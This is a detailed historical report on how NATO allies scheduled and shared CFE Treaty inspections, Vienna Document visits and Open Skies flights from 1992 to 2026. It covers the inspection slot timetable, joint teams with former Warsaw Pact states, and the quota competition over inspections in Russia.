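A team that inspected one site lost no time to the slot, but a team that inspected two lost 12 of its 84 hours. Travel and briefings took up much of the 84 hours, so those 12 hours were a larger share of the time left for inspecting. The table adds up the most time a team could lose to travel and briefings if it named its first site as soon as the treaty permitted.

| Stage of a trip with two inspections | Hours |
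|---|---|
| Wait at the point of entry before naming the first site | 1 |
| Journey to the first site | up to 9 |
| Site diagram, choice of unit and briefing | up to 1.5 |
| Journey to the second site | up to 9 |
| Site diagram, choice of unit and briefing | up to 1.5 |
| Journey back to the point of entry | up to 9 |
| Total | up to 31 |

Under the treaty's allowance, such a team had 53 hours left for inspecting, writing reports and sleeping. In a three-day slot it had 41, nearly a quarter less. Journeys of more than nine hours could widen this gap, because the treaty does not count the excess against a team's time in the country, but the excess would still have used up part of the slot.

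Of the 33 American trips, 22 went to one site and 11 went to two. Russian teams worked differently. The first to visit Britain arrived on 20 July 1992 and stayed for seven days. It asked to search an area near Catterick in the north of England, then inspected two barracks in Colchester and one at Wimbish. A NATO team on the 1992 timetable would have needed at least two slots to visit four sites and would have had to hurry at all of them.

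Russia's two trips to American sites followed the same pattern. The reports from the August trip cover five sites in Germany, from Giebelstadt to Babenhausen, and are dated 14 to 21 August. The treaty allows 192 hours, or eight days, for five inspections. A NATO team with a single slot had less than half that time.

The slots explain only part of the difference. The American teams that had two slots in a row got 144 hours. That was enough for three inspections, for which the treaty allowed up to 120 hours in total, but none of these teams inspected more than two sites. The US Air Force also kept two C-141 transport aircraft on standby at Rhein-Main, near Frankfurt, for trips to the former Soviet Union.

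The timetable also let the agency plan its inspections abroad and its escort duty at home on the same calendar. American escort teams took turns on standby to receive Eastern inspectors, and their three-day rotation matched the NATO slots.

The best evidence that the timetable worked comes from the treaty's second 120-day rush, between November 1995 and March 1996. Harahan and Kuhn's *Residual Level Validation Period* reports that NATO countries carried out 246 of the 247 inspections open to them, again about two a day. Eastern states carried out 183 of a possible 254, or 72 percent. Money probably explains much of that gap, so the difference can't be credited to the timetable alone. But 246 inspections would have been hard to complete if allied teams had regularly had to wait for one another. Colonel Kenneth Guillory, who commanded the American inspectors in Europe, praised the VCC's deconfliction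 work in his review of the period.

### Notices, calls and faxes

Canada and the United States disagreed about when inspections could begin. Canada regarded the team's arrival as the first step in carrying out the treaty, so it notified Russia before the treaty took effect that its first team would arrive on 17 July 1992, the day it did. The United States regarded the notice as the first step, so it waited until 17 July to send one, and its team was due on 18 July. The difference did no harm because Russia had to accept two teams at once. But slots lasted only three days, so a similar disagreement later could have made one ally's inspection run into the next ally's slot.

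A more serious problem was that official notices did not always arrive. The treaty's members were supposed to send them over a new communications network of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE. The network was meant to link 35 capitals and three institutions through a switching centre at The Hague, but only part of it was working in July 1992. The Soviet Union had asked for only one terminal, in Moscow, so after the break-up Russia was the only former Soviet state with the equipment to connect. The other new governments had more urgent uses for their money.

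The US State Department therefore also sent notices through its embassies, whose staff sometimes had to carry them by hand to the right office and wait for a written reply. The protocol gives the host three hours to acknowledge a notice. Practice inspections before the treaty took effect had shown that some embassy staff did not know about the notice requirements.

The first Russian trip to Britain exposed a communication problem among the receiving allies. Russia had to notify only Britain, because it planned to inspect only British sites, and it did so. Britain then had to copy the notice to the other members, but the copy sent through diplomatic channels did not reach the Americans, who needed it to send their liaison officers. Inspectors could not enter premises that the Americans used without an American representative, so a missing notice could have delayed an inspection.

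The Americans learned of the visit when the British verification agency faxed a copy of the notice directly to the American inspection agency's European office. That office alerted a liaison team already waiting in England, which met the British escorts at the point of entry, RAF Scampton. The Russians did not come across any American facilities.

Harahan and Kuhn date this fax to 18 August, two days before the Russians were due, but it must have gone out on 18 July. They also record that the team arrived on 20 July, and the report they cite for the episode covers only 17 July to 14 August. The July date also fits the rule of 36 hours' notice.

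The verification agencies had built up an informal network while arranging practice inspections. In most countries another part of the government sent the official notices, so the agencies had no direct control over them. The French, British, German and American agencies, known as the "Big Four", began to telephone one another daily and fax situation reports. The Americans had deliberately recruited staff who spoke the treaty's languages, and two of their planners spoke German with the German centre whenever they could. By Harahan and Kuhn's account, the informal network became more important than the official one early in the baseline period.

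The calls probably also helped with the timetable. When a NATO team went to Ukraine or Belarus, the host was responsible for telling the other allies, and neither country was on the network. An ally that wanted to know whether another team had been delayed would have found out sooner by calling that team's agency.

The network worked less well outside the four large agencies. Turkey and Portugal saw having American officers at the point of entry as a matter of national sovereignty, and kept them away unless inspectors asked to see American forces. When a Bulgarian team came to Turkey on 27 July, the American liaison officers went to the only American facilities they knew of near the airport and waited in case the Bulgarians came there. They heard nothing from the Turkish escorts until the Bulgarians had finished two inspections and were about to leave.

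### Could a host predict an inspection?

A fixed timetable can help the country being inspected. NATO did not have to show its timetable to the Eastern states, but a host could have worked out part of it from when teams arrived. If the slots began on the same day for every ally, Russian officers would soon have noticed that teams came to Moscow every three days. Once two NATO teams had landed, the officers could also have guessed that no others would begin an inspection until the next slot.

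But the timetable also made inspections less predictable in one way, because spreading them out kept some risk of inspection until near the end of the 120 days. A host always knew how many inspections it still had to accept, so if its quota had run out in the first weeks, it would have known it was safe for the rest of the period.

The main protection was that the timetable fixed when a team would come but not which site it would inspect. A Hungarian officer who knew exactly when the next team was coming still did not know which of 58 objects of verification it would choose. The official notice narrowed this down only slightly. A team's first site had to be one that the host had linked to the point of entry named in the notice, so in a country with several such points, the notice revealed the region. It revealed very little in Russia, where the only point of entry was Moscow.

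The team named its first declared site between one and 16 hours after it arrived. The host then had up to six hours to prepare and, except in difficult terrain, had to get the team there within nine hours. If the site contained several objects of verification, the team could wait until it had seen the site diagram to choose one. A particular regiment might therefore have only about an hour's warning, while the inspectors were being briefed.

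Russia's new diagrams removed much of this protection. Since each regiment was now a separate declared site, a team had to name the regiment at the point of entry, which gave the regiment six to nine hours' warning instead of one. On 23 September 1992, Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador, complained to the Joint Consultative Group that while the inspectors were on their way, a regiment could move equipment across a road into another regiment's area, where the team had no right to look.

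This was probably more useful to a host than knowing the timetable. A regiment would have found it difficult to hide its tanks at the start of every NATO slot in case it was chosen. It could much more easily move a few vehicles once it knew inspectors were coming. In its data for December 1992, Russia went back to showing several regiments on one declared site, and inspections the following year confirmed the change. Belarus and Ukraine did not do the same.

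The Eastern states' freer way of working seems to have made their inspections harder to predict. In his review of 1995–96, Guillory listed forecasting other countries' inspections among the few things that had gone badly. In 1992 the Americans kept one escort team on 30 minutes' standby, partly because an Eastern team already in Europe could decide at short notice to go on to an American site.

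## How did multinational teams work, and why did former adversaries join them?

The timetable gave each slot to one ally, but the team that used it could include inspectors from several countries. In 1992 the guest inspectors came from other NATO members. From March 1993 some came from Eastern states, because the allies wanted those states to stop using up the quotas by inspecting one another.

### Who controlled a mixed team

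The *Protocol on Inspection* lets inspectors serve on other members' teams. It makes the state that requests an inspection responsible for the team, and that state controls the team even when it splits into smaller groups. If a Danish inspector on an American-led team broke the rules at a Ukrainian base, Ukraine would complain to the United States, which would have to remove the inspector from Ukraine.

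The inspection also counts as the leading state's own, so the limits on how often one state may inspect another apply only to the leader. A government could send guest inspectors on other countries' teams without those inspections counting toward its own limits.

Host states had some say over who inspected them. Each state circulated a list of up to 400 inspectors, and any other state could require it to remove a name. The notice of an inspection named every inspector, so the host knew who was on the team a day and a half ahead.

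Each guest took one of the nine places on a team. The leading state also had to make sure every group within the team could talk to the escorts in the agreed language, which limited how many places it could give to people who did not speak it.

### Allied guests in 1992

The allies tried out mixed teams before the treaty took effect. In August 1991, a German team with one Dutch and one French guest carried out a practice inspection in the Soviet Union. Two weeks later, a Soviet team came to Germany. Shortly before July 1992, the German verification centre ran an exercise in which teams from five allies carried out ten inspections in a week. Harahan and Kuhn write that several hundred practice inspections across Europe gave the national agencies a common understanding of the treaty and of how to inspect. This must have made it easier for an officer from one agency to work on another's team.

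Colonel Brenno Tesori of Italy became the first allied guest on an American team when he went to Ukraine on 30 July 1992. Harahan and Kuhn report that half of the American quota inspections had included allied guests, usually one or two, by the end of the baseline period. Small allies had traded inspections for guest places, but the places also gave allies with their own teams an easy way to see bases that their own quotas did not cover.

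The Americans made little use of other countries' teams in 1992 but soon used them more. The table uses Harahan and Kuhn's figures and includes visits to watch weapons being destroyed.

| Period | Inspections the United States led | American guests on other states' teams |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, July to November 1992 | 49 | 9 |
| First reduction year | 67 | 86 |
| Second reduction year | 64 | 89 |
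| Third reduction year | 56 | 50 |
| Residual level validation, 1995–96 | 38 | 56 |

The United States sent only one inspector to most of these inspections, and the other country provided the rest of the team. This allowed American inspectors to attend about 70 percent of the reduction inspections, far more than the United States could easily have led.

Guests also made extra work for American team leaders, who had to teach them American methods and train each one for a specific task on the team. Harahan and Kuhn judge that the additional inspections were worth the effort.

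The guests also helped the allies in disputes. When Russian escorts closed off parts of a base, an allied guest could report the same facts to their own government, so the United States did not have to argue alone in the Joint Consultative Group. Harahan and Kuhn credit the mixed teams with uniting the allies there, including in the dispute over the site diagrams that Russia later withdrew.

A united front did not always settle disputes over access. Harahan and Kuhn's *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* describes seven cases during the three-year reduction period in which an American team formally recorded a disagreement at a declared site. All seven concerned access, and six were in Belarus or Ukraine. As late as February 1994, Belarusian escorts still insisted that the inspected state alone decides where a site ends.

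### Eastern states inspecting one another

After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, its former members had no common schedule like NATO's and less reason to trust one another. Some were as interested in their neighbours' forces as in those of most NATO countries. When they inspected one another's declared sites, they used up passive quota that NATO wanted to use itself.

A few inspections by neighbours could use up most of a small country's quota. Hungary had to accept only five inspections a year during the reduction period. It could refuse a third from the same state, but if two neighbours carried out two each, only one would be left for all sixteen NATO allies.

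Reduction inspections caused a different problem. They had no quota, so an Eastern team could not use up NATO's share, but it could confirm the destruction of equipment before a NATO team arrived. In autumn 1993 an American major, Henry Storey, led a multinational team to a repair works at Trencin in Slovakia to confirm the destruction of 50 armoured personnel carriers. On arrival he learned that a Hungarian team had confirmed 44 of them nine days earlier. In such cases the host had usually scrapped the remains, so the NATO team had nothing left to count.

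Hungary had good reason to count its neighbour's vehicles carefully, so the destruction was probably genuine, but NATO had no proof of its own. According to Harahan and Kuhn, the allies considered it a basic principle of the treaty that each group could confirm all of the other's reductions. But the treaty did not forbid inspections within a group, so the allies could only try to persuade the Eastern states to carry out fewer.

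### Places for Eastern inspectors

The VCC invited all the treaty's members to a seminar in Brussels on 26 and 27 January 1993. There it offered Eastern inspectors places on Western-led teams if their states stopped leading inspections within their own group. An Eastern government could ask to join a particular inspection, and the VCC would arrange the place. NATO also offered to share its data on reduction inspections. It called the states that took part Cooperation Partners.

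The parties agreed to the plan in principle. NATO publicly described it as a way for Eastern states to inspect one another "without affecting the passive quota of the inspected countries". In the first joint inspection, on 16 March 1993, Italy led a team to a declared site in Romania with guests from Azerbaijan, Hungary and Poland. The visit still used one inspection from Romania's quota, but separate inspections by the four governments would have used four.

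The first Eastern guest on an American team was a Czech officer, Lieutenant Colonel Oldrich Lacina, who helped inspect a fighter regiment at Taszar in Hungary on 28 April. A survey of European arms control in 1994 published by South Korea's Ministry of Unification reports that about three of the nine inspectors on a joint team generally came from Central and Eastern Europe.

The offer was probably most useful to the newest states. Azerbaijan, Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Kazakhstan had little or no experience with arms control treaties when they joined this one in 1992, according to Harahan and Kuhn, and several were caught up in wars. A place on an Italian team let Azerbaijan see a Romanian base, a visit it would have struggled to arrange on its own. Poland needed less help because it had created a verification agency with an authorised staff of 85 in 1991.

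Joining a Western team had two drawbacks for states like Poland and Hungary. First, a guest did not control the inspection. A government worried about one neighbour could ask for a place on a team going there, but leading its own inspection would let it choose the date and the regiment. Second, joining saved little money, at least for inspections in neighbouring countries, because the point of entry could be a border crossing and the host paid for the stay in any case.

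### Western guests on Eastern teams

The Eastern states went on inspecting one another. Hungary is the clearest example. It supplied a guest inspector for the first joint inspection in March 1993, sent its own team to Trencin in September, and had an officer on an American team there in November. Nothing in the treaty prevented it from both sending its own teams and joining those of other countries.

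According to the Ministry of Unification's survey, some partners were also concerned that joint inspections left them fewer inspections of one another. NATO responded by sending Western guests to join Eastern-led teams. Harahan and Kuhn give a more practical reason for sending guests: Eastern states were still inspecting one another despite the offer of places. Both explanations may be right. If an Eastern team was going to use up an inspection anyway, a Western guest could at least see the base.

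The United States held back at first because it feared that American guests would encourage the inspections NATO wanted to discourage. It changed its policy in May 1994 because its inspectors were missing opportunities. On 15 May an American major joined a Bulgarian-led team inspecting Romanian forces, and the next day an American lieutenant colonel joined a Polish-led inspection of Ukrainian forces.

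Four months later, two Russian colonels, Aleksandr Kalinin and Gennadiy Savostyuk, served as guests on an inspection team led by an American, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Busing. The team inspected a Romanian mechanised battalion at Oradea, and the inspection report is dated 19 September 1994. Two years earlier, American and Russian officers had been arguing over the boundaries of Russian bases. In Romania, the two Russians had the same rights to enter buildings and count vehicles as the Americans on the team.

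### Joint courses and the VERITY database

NATO opened its inspector courses to Eastern officers in 1993. By 1994, about 80 students from partner countries had attended three courses in Belgium and at the NATO School in Oberammergau, Germany, according to the Ministry of Unification's survey. The VCC also held regular seminars for the heads of the verification agencies. The September 1994 seminar brought together officials from 30 countries. The VCC was still holding these seminars in 2003, when participants planned joint activities and common training.

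The partners gained access to VERITY in stages. NATO promised its reduction data in January 1993 and was sharing information from the database by November. In mid-February 1994 it made the database available to the partners more widely. By then VERITY held the reports of all Western-led inspections, along with data from the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document.

At first the exchange of inspection reports went mostly one way, because the VERITY database had no systematic record of inspections by Eastern states. Most of the treaty's members did not agree to enter their own inspections until June 1994. This helped more with the problem at Trencin than the guest places had, because with the Hungarian report in the database, an American team leader could find out before leaving that Hungary had already confirmed 44 vehicles, and could see what the Hungarians had counted.

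The late start also makes the programme hard to evaluate. Harahan and Kuhn say no complete list exists of inspections before June 1994, so nobody can tell whether Eastern states inspected one another less often after the January 1993 bargain.

### How much the programme achieved

The number of joint inspections is better documented. NATO had counted more than 60 by November 1993. The Ministry of Unification's survey gives 83 joint teams by May 1994, 31 for declared sites and 52 for reductions. That September, NATO reported almost 200 joint inspections over the previous 18 months.

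These figures are hard to reconcile if they all count the same thing. The programme produced about six joint teams a month up to May 1994, and would then have needed nearly 30 a month to reach 200 by September. NATO's figure was probably broader. One team could carry out several inspections on a trip. The May figure also consists mainly of Western-led teams, while the September figure may include Eastern-led teams with Western guests.

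Even the lower count shows that Eastern governments valued places on NATO teams. But most NATO teams at declared sites probably had no Eastern guests. The United States alone led 18 quota inspections in the first reduction year, and all the allies together had formed only 31 joint teams for declared sites by May 1994. Harahan and Kuhn's *The CFE Treaty* says virtually all NATO teams became multinational within months in 1993, and many of their guests must have come from other allies.

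The programme did not achieve its original aim of ending inspections within the Eastern group. The allies had asked the Eastern states to give up a treaty right in exchange for something less, and they had no way to enforce the deal. They did better once they began joining the inspections and recording the results instead of trying to prevent them. Western inspectors saw bases they would otherwise have missed, and a state with no real inspection service could still take part. The Ministry of Unification's survey also reports a claim that giving Western inspectors their first places on Eastern-led teams helped the partners apply the treaty's complicated rules in the same way.

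Mixed teams continued after the bargain ended. Czempiel (2003), in *Ten Years of Verification*, counts about 5,700 inspections under the treaty between 1992 and 1999. Germany led more than 400 inspections in Eastern states, about 7 percent of the total, and German inspectors joined more than 700 others as guests, including some led by Eastern states. With these guest places, Germany took part in nearly a fifth of all inspections.

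### Candour and confidentiality

Czempiel, who drew on information from the German verification centre, argues that mixed teams made inspections more credible. This is plausible, because a host can dismiss one government's report as hostile more easily than a finding on which several governments agree. It is less clear that hosts were more open with mixed teams. By November 1995, disputes had arisen in fewer than 50 of more than 2,500 inspections, but that total includes inspections by single-country teams, so it can't be used to compare them with mixed teams.

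*CFE Inspections in Ukraine* (Benei 2013) describes a late example, in which a Hungarian-led team with guests from Canada, Denmark, Italy and Poland inspected an airmobile brigade at Mykolaiv in September 2013. The team found all the equipment that Ukraine had reported, and its leader thanked the unit for its "open and frank attitude". The thanks are weak evidence of trust, because they are customary and the article appeared on a Hungarian defence website. Better evidence is that Ukraine then offered a second base for a training inspection, without telling the unit there that it was an exercise. Newly trained Hungarian and Ukrainian inspectors served as team leaders and deputies.

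The treaty's confidentiality rule forbids anyone from publicly disclosing information from an inspection without the inspecting state's consent. It does not require the host's consent, and it does not stop a guest from reporting to his own government. A host that let in an Italian team with a Hungarian guest therefore had to assume that Hungary would learn whatever the team saw. Hosts had already accepted much of this risk, since Hungary could send its own inspectors.

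The leading state also took two risks. It showed its methods to officers whose own bases it might inspect the following year, and a guest who knew the target in advance could have warned the host. The leading state could reduce the second risk by not telling guests which site it had chosen until the team had landed. During the baseline period, the Americans took allied guests on their inspections but used only Americans to escort foreign inspectors at their own sites.

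The allies also kept the planning largely to themselves. In December 2007 the United States objected when the record of an earlier VCC meeting suggested that allies had agreed to discuss the coordination of Vienna Document visits with non-members at a meeting in Vienna. The US Mission to NATO reported that the chair deferred the question to later VCC meetings, where only allies had seats.

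## How did allies coordinate Vienna Document inspections, where no state owned a quota?

The Vienna Document limits how many visits a country must accept, but it does not give any state or group a quota of visits to carry out. When the VCC divided CFE inspections, it could rely on a clause in the treaty, and each ally then notified the quota it had received. For Vienna Document visits, the allies had only an understanding among themselves. In 2007, 30 of the OSCE's 56 participating states were outside NATO, and any of those 30 could take a visit that an ally was planning to make.

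### Three inspections a year

The current text, from 2011, keeps the limits set in Stockholm in 1986. According to the OSCE's summary, a country must accept up to three inspections a year, with no more than one from any single state. The number does not depend on the size of the country's forces, so the limit is three for both Russia and Luxembourg.

A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15. A state with 61 units must therefore accept two visits, and a state with 841 or more must accept 15. Any one visiting state can insist on at most a fifth of the total, or on one visit if the total is below five.

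Vienna Document inspections go to whichever states ask first. Once three states have inspected a country, it can refuse further inspections until January. A government that wants to see a large exercise in September therefore has a reason to inspect in February instead, because the three inspections may be used up by September. If enough governments do this, the host knows by spring that it can refuse inspections for the rest of the year.

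The flat limit also put NATO as a group at a disadvantage. Russia could inspect each ally with territory in Europe once a year, which allowed it about two dozen inspections in 2007. Russia itself had to accept only three a year, and the allies had to compete for those with Ukraine, Sweden and the other participating states.

In most countries there was probably no shortage of available inspections. An encyclopedia article on the agreement, *Vienna Document*, gives an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012. The OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*, a notice from the years when the 1999 version applied, gives a similar total of around 150 visits. Some fifty states accepting three inspections each would have made about 150 inspections available a year, so on average states used a little over half of them. Many governments competed to inspect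 a few countries, most obviously Russia.

### Russia's quota in March 2014

The one well-documented year in which Russia's inspections ran out early is 2014. On 19 March, the day after Russia annexed Crimea, Sergei Ryzhkov, whose centre in the Russian defence ministry dealt with such visits, announced that a forthcoming Ukrainian visit would be the last of the year. He told Interfax that OSCE states "have spent inspection quotas" (*Defense Ministry*, 2014). Ynetnews (2014) carried a Reuters report of the same statement.

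The 2014 quota of inspections in Russia was used up in eleven weeks. When fighting began in eastern Ukraine in April, no government had a right to inspect in Russia for the rest of the year. States could still request evaluation visits, but those go to units at their normal bases and are a poor way to find out what troops are doing near a border.

The visits in early 2014 can't show what happened in ordinary years, because many governments had an urgent reason to visit Russia then and might have used up the quota by March even if they usually spread their visits out. Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that the early months mattered in calmer times too. In December 2007 the allies took note of which other states would stay away until mid-March, and in 2025, when none of the allies was inspecting Russia, most of the quota visits involving Germany still took place in February.

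### Who led and who went as a guest

The VCC coordinated Vienna Document visits for 2008 at its meeting on 19 December 2007, before the limits reset on 1 January. It did this after it had finished with the CFE quotas. The US Mission to NATO reported that the United States had "acquired" the lead for inspections in Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kazakhstan and Russia. The United States already had two evaluation visits, one to Croatia that it would lead with a Bulgarian guest, and one to Bosnia and Herzegovina that Bulgaria would lead with an American guest.

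All five countries were outside NATO at the time. Two of them, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Croatia, did not belong to the CFE Treaty, so the Vienna Document gave the allies access that the treaty could not. Russia had stopped applying the CFE Treaty a week earlier, which made a Vienna Document inspection there more valuable than it had been in November.

The cable does not explain how the committee chose between allies that wanted to inspect the same country. The committee had an agreed ranking for CFE inspections, but it may have had nothing comparable for Vienna Document inspections. It could promise the United States that the other allies would not use up Russia's three inspections first. That promise did not bind Russia, which was free to turn the Americans away once three other states had inspected it. An American team with the lead for Russia still had to get there before that happened.

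Guest inspectors let more allies take part in the three inspections. As under the CFE Treaty, an inspection with guests counts only as the leading state's. A Vienna Document team has at most four inspectors, so three inspections can include at most twelve nationalities. NATO had 26 members in 2007, so even if allies had led all three inspections in Russia and filled every place with a different nationality, more than half of them would have had to rely on the others' reports.

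The exchange between the United States and Bulgaria also let each government see two countries while organising only one trip and using only one of its own visits. It gave Bulgaria, which had joined NATO in 2004, a chance to work with a much larger inspection agency, once under that agency's lead and once leading one of its officers.

### Sweden, Finland and other states outside NATO

An agreement among allies could keep their inspection plans from clashing, but it could not reserve an inspection for later. Suppose the allies had decided to wait until autumn to use one of the three inspections Russia had to accept each year. Any state outside the committee could have used it first, and the allies would have been worse off than if they had inspected early. To spread their visits over the year, they needed to know what the other 30 states planned, and preferably to agree dates with them.

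Some allies evidently wanted talks with non-members, which the United States resisted in December 2007. The talks would have taken place at a meeting of the heads of the national verification agencies, part of the OSCE's yearly review of how states were applying the Vienna Document. The American delegate said that the head of the US agency would not be in a position to discuss policy there.

The cable gives no further reason for the American position. The United States was probably concerned that sharing a schedule with 30 other governments, including Russia, would tell hosts when to expect a team. It was probably also reluctant to change an arrangement that gave it one of the three inspections in Russia and the lead in three other countries, since more states would have competed for these roles in a wider group.

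The allies were coordinating indirectly with two of the non-members anyway. Norway told the same VCC meeting that the Nordic and Baltic states had met in November and discussed how to coordinate Vienna Document visits. Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO only in 2023 and 2024, were not planning any visits before 15 March. The allies therefore knew that two active and capable competitors would leave the first ten weeks of the year to others, and the Americans had not had to discuss anything with them.

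The Nordic and Baltic states also agreed to work on a paper, which they might present in Vienna, about allowing more inspectors on a Vienna Document team. Larger teams would have eased the shortage without increasing the number of inspections. With six inspectors per team instead of four, the same three inspections could have included inspectors from up to 18 governments.

A neutral state could have complained that this coordination left it with fewer inspections. If 26 allies agreed in December who would go to Russia in January, a country such as Austria or Switzerland, acting alone, might find the quota gone before its own team was ready. No such complaint from Russia or a neutral government seems to be on the public record, though, and the allies could fairly have replied that they had taken no right away from anyone and that 26 governments acting separately would have been at least as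 likely to fill the quota. In 2014 the last inspection in Russia went to Ukraine, which had no seat on the committee. But because the allies knew one another's plans, they could avoid wasting requests on a country whose quota was already full, an advantage that a state acting alone did not have.

The Russian complaints on record concern a different kind of exclusion. In a statement titled *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, Kravchenko (2025), a member of Russia's delegation in Vienna, objects that the Netherlands did not invite Russia to a conference of verification agencies in Amsterdam. He also lists the states that had told Russia late, or not at all, how many evaluation visits they would accept that year.

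### The Vienna Document in 2025 and 2026

Russia no longer takes part in the inspections or in the exchange of data that the evaluation visits are meant to check. It stopped the inspections in January 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine, and gave COVID-19 as the reason, according to Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that visits to check the data ended the same month. On 16 January 2023, Russia told the other states that it would not send the data either. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023), Russia's envoy said this was because the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia and Ukraine had declared that it would not take part in that year's exchange.

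Most other governments kept reporting. Fifty states had supplied their data by February 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023), which cites the Arms Control Association. That count includes Ukraine among four states that were late, but Graef writes that both Russia and Ukraine have left the exchange. Ukraine may have sent its data that year to every state except Russia and stopped later.

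By June 2025 the Russian position had hardened. Kravchenko argued that Russia's data would reach states that were not meeting their own obligations, and that Western governments had passed information on Russian targets to a "third party" for use in strikes. He also complained that twelve states, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, had notified Russia of their evaluation quotas late, and that the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Ireland had sent nothing. That only three states sent nothing shows how much of the routine paperwork survives.

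Both sides now refuse to inspect each other. Graef describes a policy among NATO and EU members that rules out military inspections in Russia and Belarus, even if those two governments would allow them.

Germany publishes details of its visits in the federal government's yearly arms control report. The table uses the report for 2025, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*, to list every visit under a Vienna Document quota that Germany led, joined or received that year.

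| Date in 2025 | Leading state | Host | Kind of visit | Guests listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 February | Germany | Serbia | Inspection | Norway, Czech Republic |
| 16–20 February | Netherlands | Azerbaijan | Evaluation | Germany |
| 19 February | Moldova | Germany | Evaluation | None |
| 24–28 February | United Kingdom | Azerbaijan | Inspection | Germany |
| 4–8 May | Norway | Moldova | Inspection | Germany |

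Allies led four of the five, each in a country outside NATO and with at least one guest from another ally. This is the same pattern as in December 2007, but without Russia. The Dutch and British teams visited Azerbaijan within two weeks of each other, each with a German guest, which suggests that the allies coordinated their schedules. They may do this in the committee that took over the VCC's work, or the verification agencies may arrange it among themselves.

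Four of the five visits were in February. This is a tiny sample, but states seem to have kept the habit of inspecting early in the year after they stopped competing to inspect Russia. Germany received no inspections in 2025, although it would have had to accept three, so there was certainly no competition to inspect it.

Most of the activity has moved outside the quotas. Germany arranged 14 additional measures directly with the verification agencies of ten states, according to the version of the report sent to the Bundestag. Germany led five of these and received nine. Finland came twice in one week in February, and so did Georgia in November. South Korea, which is not an OSCE participating state, sent a team in April with Czech and Hungarian guests. Seven of the 14 took place during longer trips on which the same two countries also practised CFE inspections, which let them maintain both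 skills in one trip.

Visits by agreement avoid the problem the VCC was trying to solve, because they use up no quota, the two governments choose the date together, and a host that wants more visitors can have them. But a host with something to hide will not agree to a visit, and a team that comes on an agreed date is less likely to surprise the host. Such visits are useful for training inspectors and reassuring friendly governments.

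The rules have hardly changed since 2011. States had promised to reissue the Vienna Document at least every five years, and in its *Statement by the Delegation of the United States of America* (2021), the US delegation to the OSCE regretted that they had failed to do so for the second time. Graef counts over 100 amendments proposed since 2011, of which four minor ones passed. Changes require consensus, so Russia or any other participating state can block a change to the limit of three inspections.

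In 2007 the Americans wanted to keep scheduling out of the Vienna meeting of the heads of verification agencies. The heads can no longer hold that meeting officially, because it too requires consensus, but Graef reports that the agencies met informally in 2024 and 2025, without Russia and Belarus. Training also continues. The German verification centre's course list, the Bundeswehr's *Übersicht Internationale Lehrgänge 2026*, includes an international course on the Vienna Document from 22 June to 3 July 2026.

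## How did allies share Open Skies flights, aircraft and images?

Each autumn, members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed which states would fly over which others in the coming year, and so avoided the race that the Vienna Document encouraged. They agreed this in a Vienna commission that included Russia, so the VCC had much less to do than it did for CFE inspections.

### The yearly distribution

The treaty's annex *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* lists a fixed passive quota for each member. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus, which share a single quota. Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Turkey, Canada and Ukraine each have a quota of 12, and Portugal has a quota of two. Graef (2020) notes that the quotas roughly follow the size of each state's territory. No state may carry out more flights in total than it has to accept.

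The members decide by consensus in the Open Skies Consultative Commission how many flights each state may carry out over each of the others. Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), a state may use no more than half of its own quota of flights over any one country, and no more than half of the quota of flights that country must accept. The United States could therefore fly over Russia and Belarus at most 21 times a year, and Germany could do so at most six times. A state can transfer flights to another member only if the country being flown over agrees.

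From 2006 the members negotiated the distribution at a two-day conference in Vienna, which officials from capitals and the verification agencies attended, according to the Delegation of Germany's *Quota distribution* (2010). Each state first declared which flights it wanted. If too many states wanted to fly over the same country, a moderator suggested ways to share, according to *News from Open Skies* (2009) by Spitzer, a University of Hamburg physicist who belonged to the commission's working group on sensors. The German representative was the moderator at the time. The commission then adopted the result as a formal decision, normally in October.

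States then had to set dates for their flights. A host doesn't have to accept more than one flight at a time, and a team has up to 96 hours from its arrival to the end of its flight. By 1 November, states can tell one another how many flights they plan in each quarter of the following year. Those planning to visit the same country then agree on an order, or draw lots if they can't. They may plan at most 16 flights over one country in a quarter, which would take up to 64 days.

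NATO drew up its CFE timetable privately, but Open Skies members send the agreed order of flights to everyone, including the host. Russia therefore knew which teams to expect in a quarter, and in what order. Each team disclosed its route only after it arrived, about 24 hours before the observation flight.

### What the allies settled among themselves

The VCC probably did not allocate Open Skies flights. No public record seems to show it doing so, and it met to coordinate other inspections for 2008 on 19 December 2007, two months after the commission in Vienna would normally have distributed the 2008 flights. The VCC's mandate did cover conventional arms control agreements in general, and NATO put practical aspects of Open Skies on the programme of the committee's May 2003 seminar with partner states.

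The allies seem to have prepared for the Vienna conference mainly through direct contacts. *Open Skies* (2008), a leaked cable from the US Mission to the OSCE, says the American request for 2009 should go out by mid-September, ahead of a meeting on 9 and 10 October. The Americans tried to arrange shared flights before the meeting and were willing to hold further bilateral talks afterwards. Members of the Western European Union also had their own arrangement with Russia, dating from 1995. It let them make extra flights once all the quota flights were finished (US Mission to the OSCE, 2009).

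The allies reached an understanding within NATO that they would not fly over one another. The United States proposed it, according to *Open Skies in Turbulence* (Spitzer, 2011). Hungary and Romania had to end the Open Skies agreement they had signed with each other in 1991 after they joined NATO. The plan for 2008 contains no flights by one ally over another.

The understanding left many flights unused. In 2008 the members planned 118 of the 296 flights they were entitled to. The United States planned only 15 of its 42, and 14 of those were over Russia and Belarus. Each time a country joined NATO, the allies had one fewer country to fly over.

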